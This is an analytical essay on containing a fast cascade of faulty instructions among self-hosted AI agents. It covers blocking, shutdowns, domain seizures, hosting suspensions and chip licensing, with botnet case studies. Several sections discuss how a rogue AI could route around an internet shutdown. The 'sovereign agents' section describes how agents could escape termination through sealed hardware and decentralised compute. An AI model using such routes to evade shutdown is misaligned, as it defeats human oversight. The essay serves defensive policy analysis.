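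A long-lasting block aimed at a pirate stream can later hit somebody else's website or mail server, because hosting companies give old addresses to new customers, as APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains. Sommese and colleagues found hundreds of legitimate websites affected, which they consider a lower bound. Techdirt's *Italy’s Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* lists some of them, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. For a time, Piracy Shield also blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to show customers its notice about blocked sites.

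Spain has had similar trouble. Its football league, La Liga, and the telecoms company Telefónica obtained a court order requiring providers to block pirated streams during matches. The blocks also made legitimate sites on Cloudflare's shared servers unreachable. France long required its regulator to verify each report and limited every block to a fixed period. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why there were few complaints. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking.

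It is unclear how much illegal streaming the Italian blocks prevent. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports some evidence of a reduction. Another TorrentFreak article, *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts*, describes a limited effect on piracy rates and rising losses for copyright holders. Some streaming operators seem to have moved to new addresses as providers blocked the old ones.

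Half an hour would often be fast enough for a cascade among agents, since the cascade doubles only once in that time in the test case. If the faulty instruction came from a single server, providers could block that server for agents in homes across the country. However, agents would still spread the instruction through messages to each other, and the block would also affect anyone else using the server's address. A block that expired after a day unless renewed would at least avoid the damage that builds up as addresses change hands.

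### Shutting down routes, names or exchange points

A government that can't identify the agents could try to shut down the networks around them. Vermeer considers three ways to do this against a rogue AI, and examines whether the United States could carry them out worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help.

The first uses the Border Gateway Protocol, through which autonomous systems make their route announcements. A small group of very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. This requires three assumptions:

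- The US government can control nearly all Tier 1 providers at the same time, although most of them are probably based abroad and there is no published list.
- The AI can't arrange fast enough connections through smaller networks and private links.
- The providers can carry out the order quickly, before monitoring systems notice the change and automatically reverse or filter it.

Vermeer doubts the second assumption most, because a capable AI might find new routes through systems it already controls. He also considers attacking the certificates in BGPsec, a security system for routing announcements. This attack would have fewer targets because BGPsec relies on a few central authorities, but too few networks use BGPsec for the attack to reach the whole internet.

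The second way is to shut down the root name servers, which are the top level of the domain name system and direct lookups to the servers responsible for endings such as .org. Seizing an individual domain is a separate measure that depends on registries and registrars. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the more manageable option.

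This would take effect slowly, because a provider's name server stores earlier answers and uses them until they expire instead of querying a root server for every lookup. Some operators also keep a copy of the root servers' whole list. Most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. The plan would work only if the United States can stop all 13 root servers together, stored copies don't keep the system working, and the AI needs names. The last condition is doubtful, because software can save numeric addresses and connect to them directly.

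The third is to disconnect the physical links. Networks exchange much of their traffic at internet exchange points, buildings where many of them connect, and submarine cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even then, private links and satellites would carry some traffic.

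He expects all three options to contain the AI at best, because none of them removes it from the machines it already runs on. Someone would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. His electromagnetic-pulse option, detonating nuclear weapons in space, would also do massive harm to power grids and risk nuclear war.

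Ordinary self-hosted agents would be easier to disrupt than the AI in this paper. Most couldn't build new routes, and many would stop working if their name lookups failed. A worldwide shutdown still wouldn't be a sensible response to them. A national shutdown is more feasible because a government can give orders to the providers in its own territory, as Egypt's did in January 2011. Vermeer thinks that controlling all the Tier 1 providers based in the United States might be enough to isolate the country from the rest of the world. Connections inside the country would still work, and agents could keep using any messaging service with servers there.

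### Customer isolation and national shutdown in the test case

At hour 3 the faulty instruction has reached about 6,000 agents, about 3,600 of them in homes. If providers could immediately recognise every affected home agent and isolate its household, the instruction could spread further only through the 40,000 rented servers. This would delay it by about 3 hours, the same delay as disconnecting all 60,000 home agents. By hour 8, when half of the servers would be affected, providers would have isolated about 30,000 households, or one in a thousand.

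If hosting companies also isolated affected servers, the cascade could die out. An affected agent at first passes the instruction on about once every 43 minutes, so the companies would have to isolate each server within about 43 minutes of its infection. This limit is the equivalent of the 20-minute rule from the Code-Red simulation.

Present practice is far from that. If providers recognised only 10% of affected home agents, as in the Mirai study, but isolated them immediately, the delay would shrink from 3 hours to about 8 minutes. With daily reports there might be no delay, because the instruction reaches almost every agent within ten hours. Providers would also have to isolate 3,600 households at once, twice as many quarantines as Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted in seven months. That study covered one medium-sized provider. A whole country has more capacity, but probably not enough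 for thousands of cases in an hour.

A national shutdown does not require detecting which households run agents. If the government stops only home broadband, it disconnects 499 households without an agent for every household with one. Coverage is 0.6 as long as nobody switches to a mobile connection, so each hour of shutdown delays the cascade by 36 minutes. To delay it by 3 hours, the government must disconnect all 30 million households for 5 hours.

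Stopping all traffic inside the country, including mobile networks and rented servers, would raise coverage to 1. Each hour of shutdown would then delay the cascade by an hour, but hospitals, shops and banks would also lose their connections. Shutting down the root name servers would take effect too late, since most lookups would still work when the cascade finished.

Even a complete internet shutdown only gives owners time to remove the instruction. The government could warn them by radio and television, but they might need the internet to download a fix. A nationwide walled garden, open only to update servers and essential services, would let them download it. Providers would have to build it before the emergency, with enough capacity for 30 million households.

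## Domain names and hosting

If many agents fetch something from the same domain name, a company that manages the name can affect all of them by taking it away, without knowing which households have agents. Hosting companies have more direct power, because they can stop the rented server an agent runs on.

### From a name to a server

Suppose an agent downloads an add-on from a site under example.org. Its machine sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses and usually belongs to the internet provider. Unless the resolver has a stored answer, it contacts a root server, which directs it to the registry for .org. The registry's servers direct it to the name server that the owner of example.org chose, which supplies the numeric address. The owner bought the name from a registrar, which told the registry which name server to list.

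Several parties can break this chain. The registrar or registry can suspend the name, which makes lookups fail everywhere. The registry can also list a different name server, so that the name leads to someone else's machine. Defenders often choose a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic meant for a harmful site and records its source. Under a court order published by the U.S. Department of Justice, seized names lead to FBI domains, where visitors see a seizure notice. The operator of a resolver can also change the answer, but only for its own users.

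A court can sometimes order the seizure of a domain name even if the registrar is abroad. In a 2026 affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an FBI agent applied to seize a .com name registered through GMO Internet, a Japanese company, but the registry for .com, Verisign, is American.

Cached DNS answers delay the effect of seizing a domain name, typically by minutes or hours. A seizure works only if the agents rely on a name that defenders can identify and seize. In 2026, American authorities seized three domain names used by QScan and QTRouter, two hacking tools linked to the Chinese government. Both tools stopped working because the names were written into the programs, according to CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*.

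An ordinary OpenClaw agent with a local model has no domain name of its own that could be suspended. It uses services such as Telegram, and suspending their domain names would cut off millions of people. To stop the agent this way, defenders would have to find a domain name that its harmful behaviour depends on.

### WannaCry: one name was enough

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment, and it spread by itself between Windows computers. On 12 May 2017 it hit hospital systems across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped it, recounts that day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

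Lookup records show that the worm was active from about 8:00 a.m. UTC. Hutchins obtained a copy after about 1:30 p.m. UTC. When he ran it on an isolated machine, it tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered the name and pointed it at a sinkhole, as he routinely did. He had registered several thousand such names in the previous year to count infected computers and help warn their owners.

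Hutchins didn't yet know what the domain name was for. WannaCry tried to connect to it before encrypting anything, and exited if the connection succeeded. That evening a colleague told Hutchins, wrongly, that registering the name had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then ran the worm twice, first with the name reachable and then with it blocked, and only the second run encrypted his test files. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* also concludes that the registration effectively ended the attack. Sophos thinks the check was probably meant to detect test machines, some of which answer every lookup, rather than to serve as a deliberate off switch.

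WannaCry had been spreading for at least five and a half hours when Hutchins registered the name. The registration did not help computers that the worm had already encrypted, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that checked a different domain name. Check Point registered that name too and saw about one connection a second.

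Blocking the name would have let the worm continue. A reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center warned providers that if they redirected lookups of the name without running a web server to answer, the worm would not stop on infected computers. The same reader had lost their connection after visiting a web page that merely contained a link to the name.

### Conficker: 50,000 names a day

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, could receive instructions through many domain names. Each infected Windows computer used the date to calculate a list of new names and tried to contact them. Computers running the same version calculated the same list, so the worm's creator needed to register only one of the names, while anyone trying to prevent the creator from controlling the computers had to block them all.

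Researchers worked out how Conficker calculated its domain names, so they knew the names in advance and at first bought them one by one. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) estimates that registering 500 names a day, enough for the first two versions, would have cost thousands of dollars daily for the foreseeable future. The security company FireEye had earlier tried the same approach against Srizbi, a botnet (a group of infected computers under common control) that sent spam. FireEye registered Srizbi's names ahead of its operators for about two weeks, then ran out of money, and the operators regained control.

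Microsoft, several registries and some security researchers formed a voluntary coalition, the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes its work. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees. Three companies ran the five domain endings that Conficker's first version used, so their cooperation covered all of them. The second version added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help. When the coalition announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

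The author's reply came within weeks, in a third version that would begin using its new list on 1 April:

| Version | Names per day | Domain endings | Names each computer tried | Share of computers that one missed name could reach in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (November 2008) | 250 | 5 | 250 | 100% |
| B (December 2008) | 250 | 8 | 250 | 100% |
| C (February 2009) | 50,000 | 110 or 116 | 500 | 1% |

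The last column is calculated from the two before it. A computer with version C tried 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If each computer chose at random, the author would have needed about 69 unblocked names to reach half of the computers in a day. Version C therefore made each name the defenders missed less useful to the author, but it also multiplied the defenders' daily work by 200.

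Most of the new domain endings belonged to countries. SecurityWeek counts 103 of these and explains that country registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and had to follow local laws, some of which got in the way. The coalition had less than three weeks to reach all the registries. One took the request as a threat, and a few others replied that registering the names would break their countries' rules.

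Even so, the coalition blocked every name on 1 April. A week later the worm's author updated the infected computers anyway, because version C could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. He used this to install a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell fake antivirus software. A 1% chance mattered because one updated computer could pass new code to others without contacting any domain. *Conficker Sinkhole*, by Zeigast, a sinkhole operator from the coalition, concludes that anything less than complete blocking was a failure. It also describes the work as mostly an unfunded mandate.

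Before April, the coalition mistakenly left two domain names unregistered, one on 10 March and one on 17 March. The author used them to upgrade more computers to version C. According to the review, nearly a million computers in all had moved to that version.

The calculated names sometimes belonged to real websites, but legitimate owners made few complaints. Millions of infected computers were due to contact an address owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, but the airline redirected it to a sinkhole in time. Some analysts told the reviewers that China had taken over existing names without checking who used them.

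The Rendon Group concludes that the coalition kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet but failed to clean the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B. The first conclusion rests mainly on interviews with 15 of the coalition's own members. The group acknowledges that the worm's author didn't seem to have tried his hardest, so he may have given up for other reasons.

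### What court orders add

A court can compel a registry or hosting company to act, and it can authorise measures that would otherwise be illegal. On 19 March 2026, American authorities used seizure warrants against four botnets of household devices, while Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026), which carries the official announcement, lists domains and virtual servers among the seized assets. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) puts the number of compromised devices at more than three million. The botnets overwhelmed websites with traffic, often to extort money.

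Krebs on Security gives no date for the start of the planning. The oldest of the four botnets, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024, and its offshoot Kimwolf in October 2025. The authorities therefore took up to five months to act against Kimwolf and perhaps more than a year to act against Aisuru. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that most such attacks in 2025 lasted under ten minutes, so a takedown can prevent later attacks but not interrupt one that has begun.

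The conditions for regrowth existed before the operation. In January, a security company published the flaw that Kimwolf used. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. Seizing servers stops the operators from sending orders, but a device with the flaw stays open to the next botnet. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects the Chinese state to be as persistent, because its botnets are too useful to give up.

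Sometimes a court lets investigators go further and remove the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the authorities and their partners cleaned more than 100 servers in November 2026, and that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Lifetime totals can make an operation look larger than it was. SocksEscort, a network of hijacked routers, infected 369,000 devices in about 16 years, but Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) reports that it had only about 8,000 routers a month before the takedown.

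Botnets without a central server more closely resemble agents that pass messages among themselves. CyberScoop attributes the 23-year survival of one such botnet, Sality, to this design. Each infected computer kept a list of "super peers", other infected computers that held the network together. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than 20 Years* explains that Sality did not check whether a super peer was genuine, so any machine that answered in the right format could join. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike and its partners gradually replaced the entries on these lists with their own sinkholes, until the infected computers could no longer find the operator.

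CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that Sality had infected over 15,000 machines. The operation against it still needed the police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes seizures of related domains in the United States and action against others in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. A CrowdStrike researcher told The Next Web (2026) that it was their most complex botnet takeover. Agents that verified each other with digital signatures would not have Sality's weakness.

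An operator can also keep several channels open for sending instructions. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, received instructions through the Solana blockchain, the file-sharing network BitTorrent, the titles of Google Calendar events and ordinary rented servers. The first three don't depend on a domain name that belongs to the botnet. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four channels simultaneously in May 2026. CrowdStrike explains in TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* that closing only one would have let the operators rebuild quickly through the others.

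All of these operations required defenders to study the malware first, and most required agreement between countries. Both are easier against a botnet that has existed for years than against a cascade less than a day old.

### What a hosting company can stop

Most rented servers are virtual. The hosting company uses software to divide a physical machine into slices and rents each one to a different customer. Because the company controls that software, it can stop a slice without the customer's password. It can also block the network connection while leaving the slice running, or pause the slice with its memory intact. Pausing is the gentler choice if the company may have made a mistake, because the server can later resume where it left off.

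This is more selective than blocking a shared internet address, although anything else on the same rented server stops too.

Because hosting is also concentrated, three Chinese cloud companies could have reached about half of the OpenClaw instances visible in March 2026. They could also look for agents in ways that an internet provider can't, for example by scanning their own networks for OpenClaw's control page. A scan would find installations but wouldn't show which ones had received a faulty instruction. Inspecting a customer's disk or memory might show that, but it would intrude considerably on the customer's privacy.

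Otherwise the company waits for a complaint, which usually arrives by email or web form. No deadline for handling these reports binds hosting companies everywhere. ICANN's standard contract gives registrars 24 hours to review well-founded reports of illegal activity from the police and similar bodies, and the reviewer must have authority to act. The deadline covers only the review, and the registrar decides what action is appropriate.

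A hosting company that knows who its customers are could more easily warn the owner of a misbehaving agent and stop a suspended customer from opening another account. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but not their domestic ones. It had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

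CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025) also recommends identity checks. The US cybersecurity agency published this guidance in November with other American agencies and those of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance suggests that internet providers ask prospective customers for proof of identity and bank details, which providers can test with a one-cent payment. It also suggests having customers send a verification code, because some criminals use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages. Companies don't have to follow this advice.

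### Hosts that refuse to cooperate

The guidance is mainly about bulletproof hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and don't respond in good faith to complaints or court orders. Some demand so much paperwork that takedown requests fail. Increasingly, they lease or steal capacity from ordinary companies and resell it, so the company that owns a machine may not know how it is being used.

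Other networks could refuse all traffic from a bulletproof host by blocking everything announced under the number of the autonomous system it uses. But these hosts often spread their servers over several autonomous systems and make up only a small part of each, so blocking those systems would also cut off many innocent customers. A host with its own number can apply for another and receive it within two to five business days. Once it moves its addresses to the new number, the old filter no longer blocks them.

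CISA and its partners recommend filtering individual IP addresses or ranges where possible, with regular reviews to unblock addresses that have passed to legitimate users. Italy's Piracy Shield lacked such reviews. For persistent offenders, CISA and its partners suggest that providers agree on a fixed blocking period, such as 90 days, and renew it if the host does nothing.

Getting a new number takes two to five days, so a bulletproof host could use one to defeat a long-term block but could not get one within the ten hours that the cascade takes in the test case. It could, however, have a spare number ready. The bigger difficulty is that someone must decide on the block within those ten hours and accept the harm to other customers.

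### The cost of concentration

A few large companies can stop many agents, but their outages also affect many people. On 20 October 2025 an automated system at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, emptied the address record for a database service in northern Virginia, so programs that relied on the database could no longer find it. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but the resulting faults took most of the day to clear. The messaging app Signal and the websites of several British banks were among the services that failed.

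The outage is a fair measure of what could go wrong if a hosting company suspended servers under a faulty automatic rule, although stopping some agents would not require switching off a whole region. Such an error at a small company would affect a few thousand customers, but at Amazon it could interrupt banks in another country. Limiting how many servers the rule may suspend in an hour would reduce this risk, but would also make the rule less useful against a fast cascade.

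### Removing a model from its repository

Hugging Face and similar sites could delete an open-weight model that proved dangerous, which would stop new downloads from those sites. An agent that already has the model would keep working, because Ollama loads the file from the machine's own disk without contacting the repository. In the test case, all 100,000 agents have their models before the cascade begins, so deletion would gain no time.

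People who have the file can also upload it elsewhere or share it directly. Deletion is most useful in the first hours after publication, when few copies exist, or for an obscure model that nobody has saved.

Closing the model repository could also slow a different kind of cascade, in which agents install complete copies of themselves on new machines. Each copy needs the model, and if the repository is closed, an agent has to send the file itself. Sending a 20 GB model takes more than two hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, but under three minutes from a rented server that uploads one gigabit a second. The closure would therefore slow copying from homes far more than copying from data centres, unless the agents found the file on another site.

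### Could an agent have no host to appeal to?

A hosting company can stop a server because it controls the machine and can refuse the customer's money. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that newer technology could remove this control and produce agents that cannot be terminated. They describe six layers that such an agent would depend on: physical cables and data centres, internet protocols, a blockchain, a marketplace for computing power, sealed hardware, and the agent itself.

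Two of these layers replace the hosting company. In a decentralised marketplace, many independent people rent out their machines, and programs on a blockchain assign the work and pay them in tokens. Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. It can also prove cryptographically which program is running inside.

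In this argument, an agent keeps the keys to its cryptocurrency inside the sealed hardware, so nobody else can take its money. It uses the money to rent machines from people who cannot see what they are running. The programs that assign the work have no administrator who could exclude the agent, so no single party, including its creator, can shut it down. Hu and Rong cite Spore.fun, a platform on which agents issue their own tokens and can create further agents, as an example close to this ideal.

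The term "non-terminable" is stronger than Hu and Rong's argument supports. They define it to mean that no single party can in practice override the system, and they accept that several parties acting together might succeed. They also write that the agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer. The paper is a conceptual analysis with examples and doesn't test what happens when someone tries to shut such an agent down.

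Sealed hardware hides a program from the machine's owner, but the owner can still shut the machine down. The agent then survives only if it has saved its memory and keys somewhere else and another machine takes over. Because all sealed programs look alike from outside, an owner who wants to stop one particular agent may have to stop every sealed program on the machine.

Others accept the proof of what is running only if they trust the keys of the company that made the processor. A strong model also needs powerful processors with this feature, and far fewer people rent those out than have a spare laptop. The agent must also keep earning, because it can't pay for machines if its tokens lose their value. Hu and Rong themselves suggest economic dependence as a possible means of governance. Truth Terminal, another of their examples, gained its influence through an account that the social network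 X could have suspended.

Their argument is strongest against orders addressed to one company. A court that orders a cloud provider to stop a server can expect the server to stop, but an order to one participant in a marketplace only moves the agent to another participant. Pressure on hosting companies would therefore reach fewer servers, because it would not affect any of the 40,000 rented servers that moved to such a marketplace.

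### Names and hosts in the test case

Hosting companies can reach at most the 40,000 agents on rented servers. Stopping all of these at hour 1 instead of hour 3 would raise the time gained from 1.3 hours to about 2.7 hours. If only three large companies act, and they host half of the rented servers, coverage is 0.2 and the gain at hour 3 is about 30 minutes.

The companies could limit the disruption by stopping only the affected servers, about 2,400 at hour 3. As with isolating households, this would gain as much time as stopping every server if the companies found all the affected ones immediately. A company that waited for complaints and read them the next morning would find nearly all of its agents affected.

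Domain names are useless against the basic version of the test case, where agents pass the instruction to each other in messages. Now suppose that the messages contain only a link, and each agent must fetch the instruction from a fixed name before it acts. If that name stops working, no further agent is affected, wherever it runs:

| Time at which the name stops working | Agents already affected | Agents spared |
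|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 400 | 99,600 |
| Hour 3 | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| Hour 5.5 | 67,000 | 33,000 |
| Hour 24 | Nearly all | Almost none |

Hutchins could have registered WannaCry's domain no earlier than about hour 5.5. Defenders acting at the same pace here would spare only a third of the agents. Cached DNS answers would reduce the benefit further. If defenders took control of the domain at hour 3 but every resolver kept using its old answer for an hour, up to 20,000 agents would be affected before the cascade stopped.

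If affected agents regularly check the domain name for new orders, defenders who control it could block it or, with a court's permission, might use it to publish an instruction to stop. The instruction would work only if the agents accepted unsigned instructions, and Conficker's author used encryption to keep others from sending it commands. Sending commands to thousands of other people's machines also carries risks.

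All this assumes that the name belongs to the attacker or serves no other purpose. If the instruction is on a page of a large code-sharing site, suspending the site's name would cut off every programmer who uses it. The site's staff could instead delete that one page in minutes.

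## Graphics processors and other hardware

Blocking a domain name or suspending a rented server may not affect an agent whose program and model both run at home, but that agent still needs a processor. The most suitable kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, which does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, but the same design suits the multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation.

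Control over who can buy GPUs affects how many agents people can run in later years. Stopping a cascade already under way would require control over chips that people already own and use, and nobody has that control over GPUs in homes today.

### A concentrated supply

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures its most advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

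The United States uses this concentration to restrict who can buy advanced chips, and it has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. For example, sellers must have the chips tested independently in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

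The policy had tightened by the end of the year. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes an interim rule of 16 November that requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

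Some chips still reach buyers barred from having them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this to a Senate committee on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer".

Even perfect enforcement of the chip export rules would barely affect self-hosted agents. CBS News notes that the rules cover only the most advanced chips, most of which go to data centres. The rules for China also cover the fastest gaming cards, but people in most other countries can buy these in ordinary shops.

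Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million of its RTX graphics processors, the line it sells mainly to gamers, were in use. The 60,000 home agents in the test case would need fewer than one in a thousand of them. If all production stopped and a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year, about 35 million would still work after ten years.

### What a home computer can run

Memory usually decides which models fit on a home machine. A model's size in memory is roughly the number of its parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bits used to store each one:

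memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round the parameters to 4 bits, which makes the model a quarter of the size but somewhat less accurate. The table is based on 4 bits per parameter, with a fifth of the memory left free for the text the model is working on.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model that fits |
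|---|---|---|
| Mid-range gaming card | 16 GB | about 25 billion parameters |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card | 32 GB | about 50 billion |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 128 GB | about 200 billion |

A machine with enough memory to hold a model may still run it slowly. To produce each word, the processor must read the parameters it is using from memory, and the DGX Spark reads its memory at less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's speed. Many recent models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 21 billion parameters but uses fewer than 4 billion at a time. OpenAI designed it to run in 16 GB of memory and to call tools, as an agent must.

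The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real gap may be wider, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests. The estimate is also more than a year old and is based on test scores, and a model that does well on single questions may still fail at a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in about 61% of attempts, but at 95% per step this falls to about 8%.

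Home models will probably keep improving even if home hardware doesn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. That estimate concerns training, but better methods also help developers fit more ability into a small model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this compression onto consumer hardware as one of three ways a model's abilities come to depend less on the size of its training run. The other two are letting a model compute for longer before it answers and connecting it to tools and memory.

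In the test case, even a model much weaker than the best ones could follow a faulty instruction and pass it on, so the gap in capability matters little. Small models can also run on an ordinary processor without a GPU, though more slowly, so controls on GPUs alone would miss some agents.

### Checking where a chip is

Most current proposals for controlling chips after their sale aim to detect smuggling. The main technical method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

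1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures the delay.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. A chip that answers over fibre within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or getting another chip to use it. The method needs a protected key, software on the chip that signs the answer, and enough servers near the places where chips should be.

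The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track exported AI processors. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a company could comply through inspections, written declarations or signals from the chips themselves.

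The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Nvidia already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes a small program on the customer's servers that collects basic information about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location.

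On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use this software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, far fewer than the 100 million RTX processors. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

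By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill.

None of these measures could stop an agent. The act would show where a chip is but would not let anyone disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Fleet Intelligence has no remote off switch either. A location check also does not show what a chip is computing, so a GPU running a harmful agent in an approved country would pass.

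### Licences that run out

To stop a chip, somebody needs control over whether it works. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) set out an influential version of this idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They propose that advanced AI chips carry an operating licence that the owner must renew:

1. A licensing body, such as a regulator or the manufacturer, signs a digital licence for one particular chip. The licence permits a certain period of use or a certain amount of computation.
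2. The chip checks the signature and starts running.
3. A protected counter on the chip keeps track of how much of the licence is left.
4. If the licence runs out before the owner obtains a new one, the chip stops or slows down.

The licensing body doesn't need a connection to the chip. It can stop the chip by refusing the next licence and waiting for the current one to expire. An owner could use a memory stick to bring a new licence to an offline chip.

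The chip must reject altered software, or an owner could install a version that ignores the licence. It must also block a return to older versions and keep a record of used licences, even after losing power. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, argued in a 2024 design that changing the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, could make some existing AI chips do this within a year. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has the necessary security features. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access and expensive equipment could defeat his design, but thinks doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be hard.

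Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a stronger version, in which a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. This design could control how people use the chip, as well as whether it runs at all.

| Proposal | What the hardware needs | Chips it is meant for | Effect on a running agent |
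|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A secret key and software that signs answers | Advanced AI chips, mostly exported | None |
| Licence in firmware | Protected firmware and protected memory | Data-centre chips such as the H100 | Stops it when the licence runs out |
| Separate monitoring processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | New AI chips built for it | Could stop it when it breaks a rule |

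Firmware updates alone can't guarantee control over chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. A manufacturer could then refuse to support the chip, but the chip would keep working with its existing software.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. According to Newsroom America, each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

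### Nvidia's objection and the reply

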